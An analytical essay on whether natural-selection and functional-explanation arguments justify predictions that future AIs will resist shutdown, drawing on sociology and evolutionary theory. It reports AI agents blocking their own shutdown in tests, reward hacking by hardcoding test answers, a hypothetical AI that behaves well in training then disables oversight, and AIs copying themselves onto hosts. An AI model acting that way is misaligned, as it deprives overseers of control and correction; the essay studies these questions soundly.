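# When Arguments from Survival Justify Predictions About AI Behaviour

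## What a survival argument claims

A survival argument is an argument that a trait will be common because things that have it last longer, leave more copies or gain more influence than things without it. Biologists reason this way about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, economists about profitable firms, and a growing number of writers about AI. A short example is that AIs that resist shutdown will be the ones still running, so future AIs will resist shutdown.

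That sentence condenses a thought experiment by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes two AIs, one that is easy to turn off and one that handles so much of its operator's daily business that turning it off would be a nuisance. The operator is much more likely to turn off the easy one, "leaving the difficult one to be propagated into the future". "Resist" therefore has a broad meaning here. Inconvenience alone may be enough to protect the difficult AI, which need not hide, fight or want anything. But Hendrycks also imagines an AI that persuades its operator not to have an easy off-switch by arguing that the switch makes it less reliable.

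Other writers have put the idea more briefly. In a comment under Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), Carl Shulman wrote that systems which try to increase in power and numbers tend to do so, and that selection will therefore favour them if people ever produce them, on purpose or by accident, and fail to weed them out. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, gives the old story of the sorcerer's apprentice a Darwinian twist: the enchanted brooms that multiply are the ones best at dodging the axe. (Boudry doubts that present-day AI is in anything like this situation.)

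### The steps, written out

In full, the shutdown argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AIs vary in how much they resist shutdown.
2. Resistance affects which AIs last. Those that resist more are likelier to be running after people have tried to turn some of them off.
3. This effect feeds back on how common resistance is, because the AIs that last, or copies and successors that resemble them, make up more of the later population.
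4. The process goes on for long enough, in conditions steady enough, for the difference to build up.
5. So resistance to shutdown will be common among future AIs.

Selection here means any process in which having a trait changes how likely a thing is to last, leave copies or gain influence. The one-sentence version of the argument leaves out nearly everything except selection and the conclusion.

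Someone has to produce an AI that resists shutdown before anything can favour it, which is why Shulman's sentence has an "if" in it. This need for variation usually goes unmentioned because it looks trivial. The claim that resistance helps an AI last also tacitly assumes that resistance protects the AI more than it endangers it, since an operator who notices an AI resisting may get rid of it sooner. Hendrycks does address time, arguing that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, and that millions or billions of AI generations might fit into one human lifetime.

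The step that people most often leave out of a survival argument is the feedback, the causal route from a trait's effects back to how common the trait is. (Jon Elster, a social theorist, demanded that social scientists spell out this route when they explain an institution by its benefits.) An invented example shows why the feedback matters. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AIs, of which 1 per cent resist shutdown. Each month a resister has a 90 per cent chance of staying in operation and any other AI a 60 per cent chance, and the company then brings the total back up to 10,000. If it does so by copying the survivors in proportion to their numbers, the ratio of resisters to the rest grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, every month. Resisters become the majority in the twelfth month and make up 97 per cent of the total after twenty. If the company instead fills the gaps with new AIs from the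 original source, 1 per cent of them resisters, the share levels off at about 4 per cent, even though resistance gives the same protection as before.

The conclusion is also a prediction about how common a trait will be in a group. Using it to predict what one particular AI will do requires some reason to treat that AI as a typical member of the group. People who know how that AI came about may have better evidence than the group average.

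### What there is to switch off

A rough account of how developers make AI systems helps identify what in this case could vary, last or leave copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. The core of a system is a model, a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, which are numbers called weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights during training, first on an enormous collection of text, images or other data, so that the network learns general patterns.

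Developers then refine the result, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, and each gets a score, called the reward. The score may reflect human raters' judgement or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The algorithm uses these scores to change the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The word "reward" is slightly misleading, since the model need not want the score or even represent it.

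Developers combine a finished model with other software to make a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other parts. An AI agent is a system that can plan and use tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. Deployment means making a system available for its intended use, whether by the company itself or by customers. Release means giving outsiders access to the model itself, either by letting them run it on the company's computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which the company cannot later undo.

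Many copies of a model can run at once from the same set of weights. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran concurrently on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. So "switching off an AI" might mean stopping one agent, withdrawing a model from service, or deleting its weights. Retraining differs from all three because it changes the weights but doesn't delete them.

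### Three meanings of "survive"

Survival can mean continuing to exist, as when an agent keeps running or a company keeps a model in service. Hendrycks's inconvenient AI outlives the convenient one in this sense.

Survival can also mean leaving copies or successors. An agent may run for two minutes while its weights are used in millions of conversations. Lo and Zhao describe lineages of models that replicate when companies deploy them and through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Hendrycks extends the idea to models trained from scratch. A company training a new model reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before, so the new model will resemble the old one even though nobody copied any weights.

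Survival can also mean gaining influence inside a system, which doesn't require anything to die or multiply. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) applies selection to "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. For instance, one pattern might make a robot reach for litter whenever litter appears in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the AI would act differently without it. If picking up litter earns reward, training strengthens the litter pattern, which in this sense survives while other patterns in the same model fade.

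The shutdown sentence means different things depending on the sense of "survival". It may be about which agents are still running tonight, which models have the most descendants in five years, or whether a habit of avoiding shutdown grows stronger within one model during training. A trait can help survival in one sense and hurt it in another. For example, an agent that blocks its own shutdown in a test keeps running a little longer, but developers who see this may retrain the model until the habit is gone. Boudry says that AI companies do respond this way to deceptive behaviour.

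### Where selection might act on AI

Writers who make survival arguments about AI place the selection at four different points.

- During training, each update strengthens some cognitive patterns and weakens others. If a shutdown would cut a task short and lose reward, updates might strengthen whatever leads the AI to avoid shutdown.
- Before deployment, developers test their models and decide which ones to put into use. Mallen thinks earlier discussions paid this too little attention: a model that openly resists shutdown in a test may go no further, while one that conceals the tendency may pass.
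- Companies compete with one another and for users, so some models spread and rivals imitate them. Hendrycks compares web browsers, where users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome.
- AIs might copy themselves from computer to computer with nobody in control, in which case the copies hardest to find and delete would remain. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite research in which AI systems made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in host machines, an ability that did not itself come from evolution but could, they argue, open the way to it.

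These processes can favour different traits. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors grant that firms may select for docility, but point out that downstream platforms may select for engagement or for skill at evading filters. Someone who says only that "selection" favours resistance to shutdown therefore hasn't specified which process they mean.

### Explaining a trait and predicting one

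People can use survival reasoning to explain a trait they have already observed or to predict one that nobody has seen yet. Both uses appear in discussions of AI shutdown, sometimes in the same paragraph.

AI models have already shown self-preserving behaviour in tests. *SurvAIval* (2026) measured it in 15 models acting as agents, in scenarios that combined eight kinds of pressure. With all eight set high, across 12 scenarios, agents showed self-preservation in 30 per cent of episodes, and in 24 per cent it blocked the outcome they faced. The share of episodes in which it did so fell to 12 per cent when the agents faced a restriction instead of permanent deletion. In a wider set of 46 scenarios, self-preservation was most frequent, at 69 per cent, when someone asked the agents to give up access or computing power.

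One possible explanation for these results is survival. Training strengthened patterns that keep an agent going, since an agent that stops early finishes fewer tasks. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that such behaviour may be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit. A system that competently pursues a goal, knows enough about its situation and has the right tools may avoid shutdown because shutdown would interfere with the goal, whether or not avoiding it ever helped anything to survive. This is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, which Boudry treats as separate from the evolutionary argument. For some other traits, the selective explanation is more direct. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions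 to score well, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of working them out. If such code passes the tests in training, it earns reward, and the updates strengthen whatever produced it.

Explaining a trait that has already been observed means showing which cause produced it, and training records and further experiments can help. A prediction concerns a trait that can't be examined yet, so every premise has to hold in the future, perhaps for kinds of AI nobody has built and under selection that may have changed by then.

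A good explanation may also fail to predict later behaviour. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen points out that very different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and then diverge in deployment. Suppose two AIs both accept shutdown throughout training. One does so from a habit that training instilled. The other wants long-term power and behaves well to reach deployment, where it has more to gain. Training would favour both equally, but after deployment the second might try to disable the systems that oversee it.

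### The same form with a reassuring conclusion

A slightly changed version of the shutdown argument reaches the opposite conclusion. AIs vary in how readily they accept shutdown, and people keep using and building on the ones that accept it, so over the years acceptance becomes common. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) makes a similar reply to Hendrycks. Boudry compares the process to the domestication of animals, with companies, regulators and customers all pressing for obedient and helpful systems, so that AIs become the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks's own list of traits that might help an AI to spread begins with being useful to its user, ahead of merely appearing useful, preserving itself and seeking power.

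The reassuring form of the argument is the older one. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler supposed that machines would "treat us kindly" because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao start from Butler's remark and point out that an AI lineage may depend on humans and still gain nothing over its competitors by helping them. If helpful AIs make humanity richer and better able to support AI in general, unhelpful AIs share in that support without having contributed. For helpfulness to spread, people must direct some of their support specifically to helpful AIs, for example by restoring those systems first after a breakdown, and Butler's argument leaves out this feedback step.

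Another variant of the survival argument predicts that a trait will be absent because nothing selected for it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces the drive for self-preservation in living things to natural selection, which eliminated the organisms that failed to survive and reproduce. Language models have no such past. They produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they lack any drive to preserve themselves or to dominate. Unlike an argument that a trait will be present because it was selected for, this one must assume that the trait could not have come from anywhere else, such as the pursuit of some other goal or the human writing on which the models trained.

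## Functional explanation and the missing mechanism

Social theorists argued for a long time about the feedback step that survival arguments tend to leave out. Their dispute concerned functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by its beneficial effects. For example, a sociologist might say that societies have religion because it keeps them stable, or a Marxist might say that schools teach obedience because employers need obedient workers. Survival arguments about AI also start from a trait's effects.

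### Magic, rain and the uses of custom

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski lived in the Trobriand Islands, in the western Pacific, during the First World War. He reported that the islanders used no magic when they fished in the calm inner lagoon, where the catch was reliable, but a great deal when they fished in the open sea, where a man might drown or come home with nothing. He explained this by saying that magic gave people confidence when they faced dangers they couldn't control. This functional explanation is fairly persuasive, because the islanders used magic only where it would do some good.

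Malinowski also believed, much more broadly, that in any civilisation "every custom, material object, idea and belief fulfils some vital function". In *Marxism and functional explanation*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen quotes this line and separates three claims that Malinowski's school, the functionalists, failed to distinguish. The first is that all the parts of social life influence one another. A stronger claim is that they all support one another, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of conflict in real societies. The strongest is that each part is as it is because of the support it gives. Someone can reject all three and still think that a particular custom exists because of its effects, so the failure of functionalism as a general doctrine doesn't settle whether any given functional explanation is true.

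The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the approach a more careful vocabulary. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) calls the useful consequences that people intend and recognise manifest functions, and those they neither intend nor recognise latent functions. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony doesn't produce rain, but it brings scattered members of the group together for a shared activity, which may strengthen their sense of belonging. Merton thought that observers who dismissed the ceremony as superstition were labelling it instead of studying what it did.

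Merton also discusses research at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, where investigators spent about two and a half years varying the lighting to see how it affected output. Output rose whether they made the light brighter or dimmer, and it also rose in a comparison group whose lighting didn't change. They only later began to study how taking part in an experiment affected the workers' relations with one another. Greater unity among the workers may well have been a latent function of the lighting experiment, but it obviously wasn't why the experiment took place. Cohen complains that Merton never properly separated finding a thing's function from explaining the thing by that function. The rain ceremony is a harder case because its effect on the group could be part of why the Hopi kept holding it, though Merton doesn't trace how.

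### Other ways to meet the same need

Merton attacked a different weakness. Talcott Parsons, the leading functionalist of the time, held that the nuclear family was the best arrangement for bringing up small children. According to Thompson (2016), in *Robert Merton's Criticism of Functionalism*, Merton called this an untested assumption and pointed to functional alternatives, other arrangements that could do the same job. A single parent or a household of several generations might do it. The lecture notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 319* list two further assumptions that he questioned: that a practice that is good for part of a society is good for all of it, and that every practice has some positive function.

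In a 1959 essay on the logic of functional analysis, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel turned the point about alternatives into a formal objection. Written out, the kind of reasoning he criticised goes like this:

1. A society works properly only if a certain need is met.
2. If the society had a certain institution, that institution would meet the need.
3. The society works properly.
4. Therefore it has that institution.

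The conclusion doesn't follow. The first and third premises show that something meets the need, and the second shows that the institution could, but another institution might meet it instead. The argument needs a further premise that nothing else could meet the need. This is sometimes true in biology (a green plant can't live without chlorophyll), but it is rarely true of human institutions.

Hempel also saw that prediction makes the difficulty worse. A historian can check whether a society worked properly, but someone predicting its future can't, and so needs the extra hypothesis that the society regulates itself in a way that will keep meeting the need. Without that hypothesis, they are only assuming that the society will get what it needs.

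The same objection applies to AI. To finish a long task, an AI has to keep running or have something carry on in its place. It might resist shutdown, but it might instead be so useful that nobody wants to stop it, save its work so that another AI can take over, or finish sooner. Any advantage in completing long tasks favours all of these options, so anyone who predicts resistance in particular needs a further reason.

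Other philosophers doubted that a thing's function explains why it is there. Cummins argued in *Functional analysis* (1975) that almost every recent account wrongly assumed that it does. On Cummins's view, knowing what the heart does helps to explain how an animal's blood circulates, but not why animals have hearts. Asking about functions can still be a good way to begin an investigation. *What Functions Explain* (2000) treats this use of functions as uncontroversial and gives the example of a biologist who asks what mitochondria do, or who starts from the cell's need for energy and looks for its source.

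### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster, the social theorist who insisted on seeing the feedback mechanism, was a sympathetic reader of Marx who thought that Marxists used functional explanation far too freely. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, set out what such an explanation would have to establish. Let X be an institution or a pattern of behaviour, Y one of its consequences and Z a group of people. The function Y explains X if and only if all of the following hold:

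1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is beneficial for Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

In the rain example, X is the ceremony, Y is the unity of the group and Z is the Hopi. Merton makes a reasonable case for the first four conditions, but the fifth requires something more. It would hold if, for example, villages that kept up the ceremony held together and raised children who learned it, while villages that dropped it broke up. It would also hold if people who felt closer to their neighbours after one ceremony were keener to organise the next. Either explanation could be checked against the villages' history.

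The third and fourth conditions distinguish functional explanation from explanation by purposes. If the elders know that the ceremony unites people and hold it for that reason, their intention explains it. These two conditions matter less for survival arguments about AI, which can work just as well when the selection is deliberate. For example, a company that deliberately keeps its obliging models and discards the rest makes obligingness common. The effect and the feedback remain essential. The benefit also needs a narrower definition, because a trait can benefit its bearer or the bearer's users without affecting whether the trait lasts.

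Elster accepted that social feedback loops can exist, and that competition between firms might be one mechanism, but he argued that sociologists must show the feedback in each case. In biology, by contrast, natural selection is general enough that a researcher may presume a feature of an organism has a function until someone shows otherwise. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster borrows Kant's term "regulative idea" for this kind of presumption. He argues that social science isn't entitled to one, because societies have no equally general mechanism by which unintended benefits maintain the practices that produce them. Anyone who says that "evolution" will give AIs a certain trait is relying on the biologist's presumption, and would have to show that AI development resembles biology closely enough to justify it.

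### How much of the mechanism must anyone know?

Seven years later, in *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory* (1986), Elster assumed that every functional explanation presupposes some feedback mechanism and asked whether the person giving the explanation has to know what that mechanism is. He distinguished four answers, which amount to four grades of functionalism.

The least demanding view is the naive one that pointing to a practice's benefit is enough to explain it. Elster thought this was the most common view among Marxists and had several objections to it. The benefit may be an accident, or a third variable may produce both the benefit and the practice, as in a case he adapted from the historian Paul Veyne. The subjects of ancient rulers accepted their low position, which suited the rulers, though they could have kept power by force if necessary. According to Veyne,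 this acceptance came from the subjects' own tendency to reduce the discomfort of wanting what they couldn't have. Severe inequality triggered this tendency and also made acceptance useful to the rulers. Under moderate inequality, people would not have become resigned, but they would not have revolted either. So resignation appeared exactly when it would help the rulers, even though its usefulness to them did not cause it.

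AIs may avoid shutdown as a side effect of pursuing goals competently. If so, shutdown avoidance could be common among the AIs that remain in use even if it never kept any of them running, because the same competence gives people a reason to keep them.

Elster also accused naive functionalists of choosing the time horizon to suit themselves. When the state acts in the interests of capitalists, these functionalists conclude that it exists to serve capitalism. When it acts against those interests, they reply that it is protecting capitalism in the long run. Elster called this "heads I win, tails you lose". The argument is impossible to refute, and it is also inconsistent with a feedback mechanism. If the state lasts because of what it does for capitalists, the early harm should weaken it before the later benefit arrives. Only someone who plans can accept a loss now for the sake of a gain later.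 Naive functionalists can also change the beneficiary. Elster observes that Marxists sometimes explained an institution by its benefits to the ruling class and sometimes by its benefits to society in general.

The objection about time applies to some predictions about AI. A person who expects selection to produce power-seeking AIs can count an AI that defies its developers as evidence, but also an obedient one, on the ground that it is biding its time. An AI might really do that, but its patience would come from its own ability to plan, and the person would need evidence of that ability. Selection can't produce this patience directly, because it works through effects that have already happened.

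A more careful functionalist says that we know the general kind of mechanism at work even when we can't give the details, as biologists know that natural selection is at work in species whose history nobody has traced. Elster replies that circumstances change during both biological and social adaptation, but in societies they usually change before institutions have come close to fitting them. A blind process also can't anticipate these changes, because it adapts only to present circumstances.

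Even if selection is real, conditions may change too quickly for it to produce well-adapted behaviour. Suppose that a way of organising work takes ten years to spread through an industry because the firms that use it do better, but the conditions that make it profitable last only three. The methods in use at any moment will then be a mix left over from several past sets of conditions, and an economist who works out which method would be best today will often predict wrongly. Elster considers it logically possible for a world to change so fast, relative to the rate of mutation, that most organisms are badly adapted most of the time. Observation shows that our world isn't like this for organisms, but finding out whether it is for institutions or AIs would require separate observations.

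The two remaining answers are that a well-supported generalisation can stand in for the mechanism, as Cohen held, and that only the complete feedback loop is enough.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen agreed that a benefit alone explains nothing. But he thought people can often know that a thing's effects explain why it exists before they know how those effects bring it about.

His main example is an industry in which large factories replace small workshops. Large factories produce more cheaply because of economies of scale. If we find that factories grow when, and only when, growth would bring these savings, we can reasonably suppose that they grow because of the savings. We can suppose this without knowing whether managers planned the growth or smaller firms went bankrupt.

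This reasoning relies on a consequence law, which states that whenever a trait would have a certain effect, the trait is found. With A for the trait and B for the effect, Elster writes the law's form as "If (if A, then B), then A". The inner "if" answers a familiar complaint about functional explanation, that it makes a later event cause an earlier one. The savings come after the large factories and can't cause them. Cohen instead explains the factories by a fact that was already true of the industry before they existed, that larger factories would save money.

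Cohen defended giving functional explanations without knowing the mechanism by pointing to cases where this plainly works. Someone who knows nothing of genetics or evolution, but sees one insect species after another become resistant to farmers' pesticides, will correctly conclude that the insects become resistant because resistance protects them. Ordinary causal knowledge is often incomplete in the same way. For example, a person who has never heard of oxygen can be certain that a match lit because someone struck it. Cohen admitted that historians may never find examples as clear as the insects, but replied that their other explanations also rely on weaker evidence than natural scientists can demand.

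He was just as firm about the opposite mistake, which he illustrated with an invented story. Ten communities are close to falling apart because they have no religion. A prophet visits each of them. Nine reject the prophet's teaching and perish. The tenth accepts it only because its members like the prophet's looks, and it survives. This community needs a religion and has one, but the need doesn't explain why it has one. It takes further evidence to show that a religion exists because it is necessary.

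The story is instructive for survival arguments, partly because of a point Cohen doesn't draw out. There is a functional explanation of why every surviving community is religious, since the other nine died out for lack of the religion they needed. But the tenth community became religious because of the prophet's looks, so its conversion has no functional explanation.

The timing of the observation also matters. An observer who sees all ten communities before the collapse will find that only one of them acquires the religion it needs, so the law that communities acquire religion when they need it fails in nine cases out of ten. An observer who arrives after the collapse will see only the community that survived, and the law will appear to hold without exception. Evidence for a consequence law has to include the failures, which are the cases most likely to be missing when the law concerns survival.

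### Four ways to fill the gap

Cohen expected researchers to identify the missing mechanism eventually. He called this elaborating the explanation and described four forms it could take.

In a purposive elaboration, people know about the benefit and act to get it. The managers realise that large factories are cheaper and build them. This doesn't require competition. Cohen mentions planners at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, who could have enlarged every factory in an industry by decree. Elster would class this as explanation by intention, so the two writers partly disagree about where functional explanation stops.

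A Darwinian elaboration works even if nobody knows about the benefit. Some firms expand because their managers enjoy the prestige of size, or because nobody is keeping growth in check. Because customers' money is limited and the larger firms can sell more cheaply, the smaller ones fail. Cohen notes that we then can't say any particular firm grew because of the savings, which explain only the change in the industry as a whole. The same was true of the ten communities, though here Cohen uses the point to support functional explanation.

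A Lamarckian elaboration is named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms change through use during their lives and pass the changes on to their offspring. Cohen's example is an animal whose teeth become sharper from chewing food that sharp teeth chew best. This requires neither chance variation nor the death of competitors, because use itself produces the change. Cohen thought that ideologies change in a somewhat similar way. A shift of emphasis or a blurred inference can adapt an old doctrine to a new class of believers, and Christianity had served many different causes this way.

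The last form is self-deception, a special case of the purposive kind, in which the benefit motivates people without their fully admitting it. Cohen found this explanation fanciful for factories but plausible for the beliefs of a ruling class. The forms can also mix, as when an industry drifts towards larger factories through competition until managers notice the advantage and start to build them deliberately.

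Which of the four forms of elaboration is true matters, even though the consequence law is the same for all of them, because they have different implications once something changes. If managers are building large factories on purpose, they may stop within a year of learning that a new technology has made small ones cheaper. If growth depended on rivals going bankrupt, it may take decades to reverse, and may never reverse if a government protects failing firms. If the managers have misjudged the savings, purposive growth will follow their mistaken belief, whereas bankruptcies will depend on the true costs.

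### What Elster conceded

By 1986 Elster had stopped claiming that functional explanation without a mechanism was wrong in principle, and he found Cohen's proposal hard to fault on that ground. He also withdrew his earlier argument that a functional explanation could be improved only by turning it into an ordinary causal one. He gave a counterexample based on Marx's remark about talented people from the lower class who rise into the ruling class.

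Social mobility makes the regime more prosperous. Prosperity makes the regime seem legitimate, so people want to better themselves instead of overthrowing it, and it also creates openings for them to fill. The desire and the openings together produce more mobility, completing a feedback loop. A researcher might start with only a consequence law stating that mobility occurs whenever it would make the regime more prosperous, then discover that prosperity brings legitimacy and openings, and restate the law in terms of those. This improves the explanation, but it is still functional because the researcher doesn't yet know how legitimacy leads, through people's desires, back to mobility. The explanation becomes fully causal only when the researcher adds that step. Elster concluded that functional explanation was nearly as good as causal explanation, but still second best, since a complete version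 of it would be causal.

Elster still had two worries about any explanation that rests on a law. The law may reflect a mere correlation, as with the resigned subjects. Or the law may be genuine but not explain the case at hand, because another cause produced the effect first. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and Elster illustrated it by altering Veyne's example. Suppose the rulers could have persuaded the subjects to resign themselves to their position, and would have done so whenever the subjects began to think otherwise. Then it would be a law that the subjects are resigned whenever resignation helps the rulers. But if the subjects resign themselves before the rulers do anything, the rulers' interest doesn't explain how these subjects became resigned.

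Elster conceded that demanding a full feedback loop was "excessively purist" in principle, but he still thought that searching for one was the only workable research strategy. His most damaging practical objection was that the important cases are too few. Cohen wanted to explain a society's economic organisation by its tendency to advance technology, but Elster pointed out that the rise of capitalism seems to be the only instance of the law meant to explain it. He added that looking for a mechanism is usually a better use of time than looking for more instances, and that the effects in such laws are hard to specify. "Beneficial" is too vague to test, and "optimal" may demand too much, because no one can say in which year capitalism became the best system for developing technology or when it will stop being the best.

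Elster's argument seems stronger than Cohen's on the objection about numbers. Cohen's examples of the insects and the factories are convincing because there are many insects and many industries. His defence works for these cases but does little for the grand historical claims he most wanted to protect.

### Other routes from effect to cause

Some sociologists thought Elster had made the missing mechanism sound more mysterious than it was. In a 1968 book on constructing social theories, Arthur Stinchcombe defined a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of a behaviour or social arrangement are essential elements of its causes. His model has a condition that stays fairly constant, a disturbance that threatens it, and a practice that restores it. When the disturbance grows, the condition slips, which leads to more of the practice. Malinowski's fishermen fit the model if danger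 makes them anxious, anxiety drives them to magic, and magic calms them. The feedback would then be the ordinary habit of repeating whatever brings relief.

Stinchcombe held that many social, psychological and biological processes could provide the feedback loop. Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, a set of seminar papers with replies by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, counts five in Stinchcombe's list besides the kind of competition that Elster accepted. Wright's reply suggests that they may all work through the actions of individuals, as Elster wanted, and notes that Stinchcombe counts anticipated benefits as well as actual ones. For Elster, people who vote for a president because of what they expect the president to do are acting intentionally, without feedback from actual effects. Wright also notes, in a point relevant to Hempel's objection, that a consequence can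 explain why a society has some means of producing it without explaining which means it has.

The philosopher Harold Kincaid offered another defence of functional explanation. He took it to make two causal claims: that a practice has a certain effect, and that the practice persists because it has that effect. Kincaid argued that researchers can test the second claim as they test other causal claims, for example by comparing places where the practice has the effect with places where it doesn't, while allowing for other influences. Finding a mechanism would add evidence, but researchers can know the claim is true without one. Doctors had good grounds for believing that aspirin relieves pain decades before anyone found out how. This argument answers the demand for a mechanism but not the shortage of cases, since researchers still need enough cases to compare.

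The philosopher Philip Pettit conceded Elster's point about why practices exist, but argued that a benefit may still explain why a practice is resilient, or hard to get rid of. This may be true even if the benefit has so far played no part in producing or maintaining the practice. Suppose the staff of a small firm eat lunch together out of habit, and the lunches prevent many misunderstandings at work, though nobody has noticed. If the lunches stopped, misunderstandings would multiply, somebody would see the connection, and the staff would start eating together again. Pettit calls this virtual selection, a selective process that hasn't acted but would act if the practice came under threat.

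Survival arguments are used to predict something very close to resilience, so Pettit's idea is useful here. But it doesn't remove the need for a mechanism. We still need a reason to believe that the firm would notice the misunderstandings and trace them to the lost lunches before it found one of Hempel's alternatives, such as a weekly meeting.

### Predicting without the mechanism

Prediction is in some ways less demanding than explanation. Farmers who have watched many insect species become resistant to many pesticides can expect the next species to do the same without knowing any genetics. Pre-emption, which troubled Elster, does not undermine prediction. If the rulers would have persuaded any subjects who failed to resign themselves, an observer can safely predict resignation without knowing which cause will produce it, and the prediction is more secure because there are two possible causes.

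A correlation that rests on a third variable can still support good predictions, as long as that variable continues to behave as before. Resignation will keep appearing where it suits the rulers for as long as severe inequality produces both the resignation and its usefulness to them. But the prediction fails when somebody intervenes. A new ruler who tries to increase resignation by making it more useful will not succeed, because its usefulness was never the cause. AI developers intervene all the time by altering training methods, tests and deployment rules, often to change the trait that someone has predicted, so a correlation found under last year's methods may not last.

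Above all, prediction needs a law supported by enough past instances. For the shutdown argument, the law would be that whenever resisting shutdown would help AIs of some kind to stay in use, AIs of that kind come to resist it. Supporting this law would take a good number of separate cases in which resistance would have helped, a comparable number in which it wouldn't have, and a count of the AIs that would have gained from resisting but never resisted. Thousands of agents running on the same weights come close to being a single case, as do several models that one company trained by nearly the same method. Tests that find self-preserving behaviour in current models establish that the trait occurs, but not that it occurs where, and because, it would help a model to stay in use.

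The reassuring arguments also need laws. One possible law is that things that depend on human approval become docile. A test of this law would have to include things that depended on human approval and became good at seeming docile or at making themselves hard to replace.

Since there are so few cases from AI, people who make either kind of argument take their laws from fields with longer records, mostly the evolution of species, the breeding of animals and the history of markets. How well such a law applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles the old cases, which is hard to judge without knowing the mechanism. For example, insects become resistant to pesticides because a few of them already differ in ways that protect them, their offspring inherit the difference, and farmers keep spraying for many generations. Someone who knows this can check whether each condition holds for AI, which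 they couldn't do if they knew only that insects always seem to become resistant.

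## What natural selection needs in order to work

The conditions that let pesticide resistance spread are not peculiar to insects, and biologists have often tried to write them down in a form that would cover anything that evolves. The geneticist Richard Lewontin produced the version that people cite most. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

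1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their bodies, workings or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

As long as all three hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will evolve.

The principles are deliberately general. Inheritance need not involve genes and could work through culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria live in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger part of the total. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues got bare molecules of RNA to evolve in a test tube. They supplied raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. One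 mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutation was an advantage only when the chemical was present.

### When the recipe fails

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, described cases in which a population meets every condition on a short list like Lewontin's and still does not change. These cases count against treating a later version of Lewontin's list as sufficient for evolution. That version required the trait to be heritable but no longer required fitness itself to be.

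Imagine six organisms that reproduce asexually, three short and three tall. Each short one has one short offspring. Two of the tall ones have one tall offspring each, and the third has four tall offspring and three short ones. Tall parents average three offspring to the short parents' one, and their offspring are taller on average than the short parents' offspring. But the new generation contains six short organisms and six tall ones, so half are tall, as before. The parent with the most offspring was also the one that passed on its height least reliably. Something similar could happen with AI if the models that companies built on most were also the ones they altered most.

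Selection can also keep a population from changing. If medium height is best, but medium parents have some short and tall offspring, those offspring replace the short and tall individuals that selection removes. A different balance arises when a trait helps only while it is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* cites Michio Hori's study of fish in Lake Tanganyika that eat scales bitten off other fish. Some have mouths that twist to the left, others to the right. Prey guard against the more common direction of attack, so the rarer form feeds better and increases until the two are about equally common. Someone who measured the rare form's advantage and assumed it would last would wrongly predict that the form would take over.

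The recipes can also miss changes that do occur. Suppose type A divides in two every day and type B every two days. Each individual leaves two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. After ten days, though, a single A has become 1,024 and a single B only 32. Godfrey-Smith concludes that such recipes are idealisations. They work for populations with separate generations, such as annual plants, and apply to most other organisms only roughly.

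### The Price equation

George Price, an American who had been a chemist and a science journalist before taking up evolution, supplied a better way to keep track of these cases. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) was a first announcement of the mathematics behind what is now the Price equation:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a number that describes each parent. It might be height, or 1 for a parent with some trait and 0 for a parent without it, so that the mean of z is the share of the population with the trait. The number of offspring or copies a parent leaves is w, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. Survival can also count towards w. In *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, fitness is births minus deaths plus one, so an individual that stays alive counts as one of its own offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's z and the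 average z of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents.

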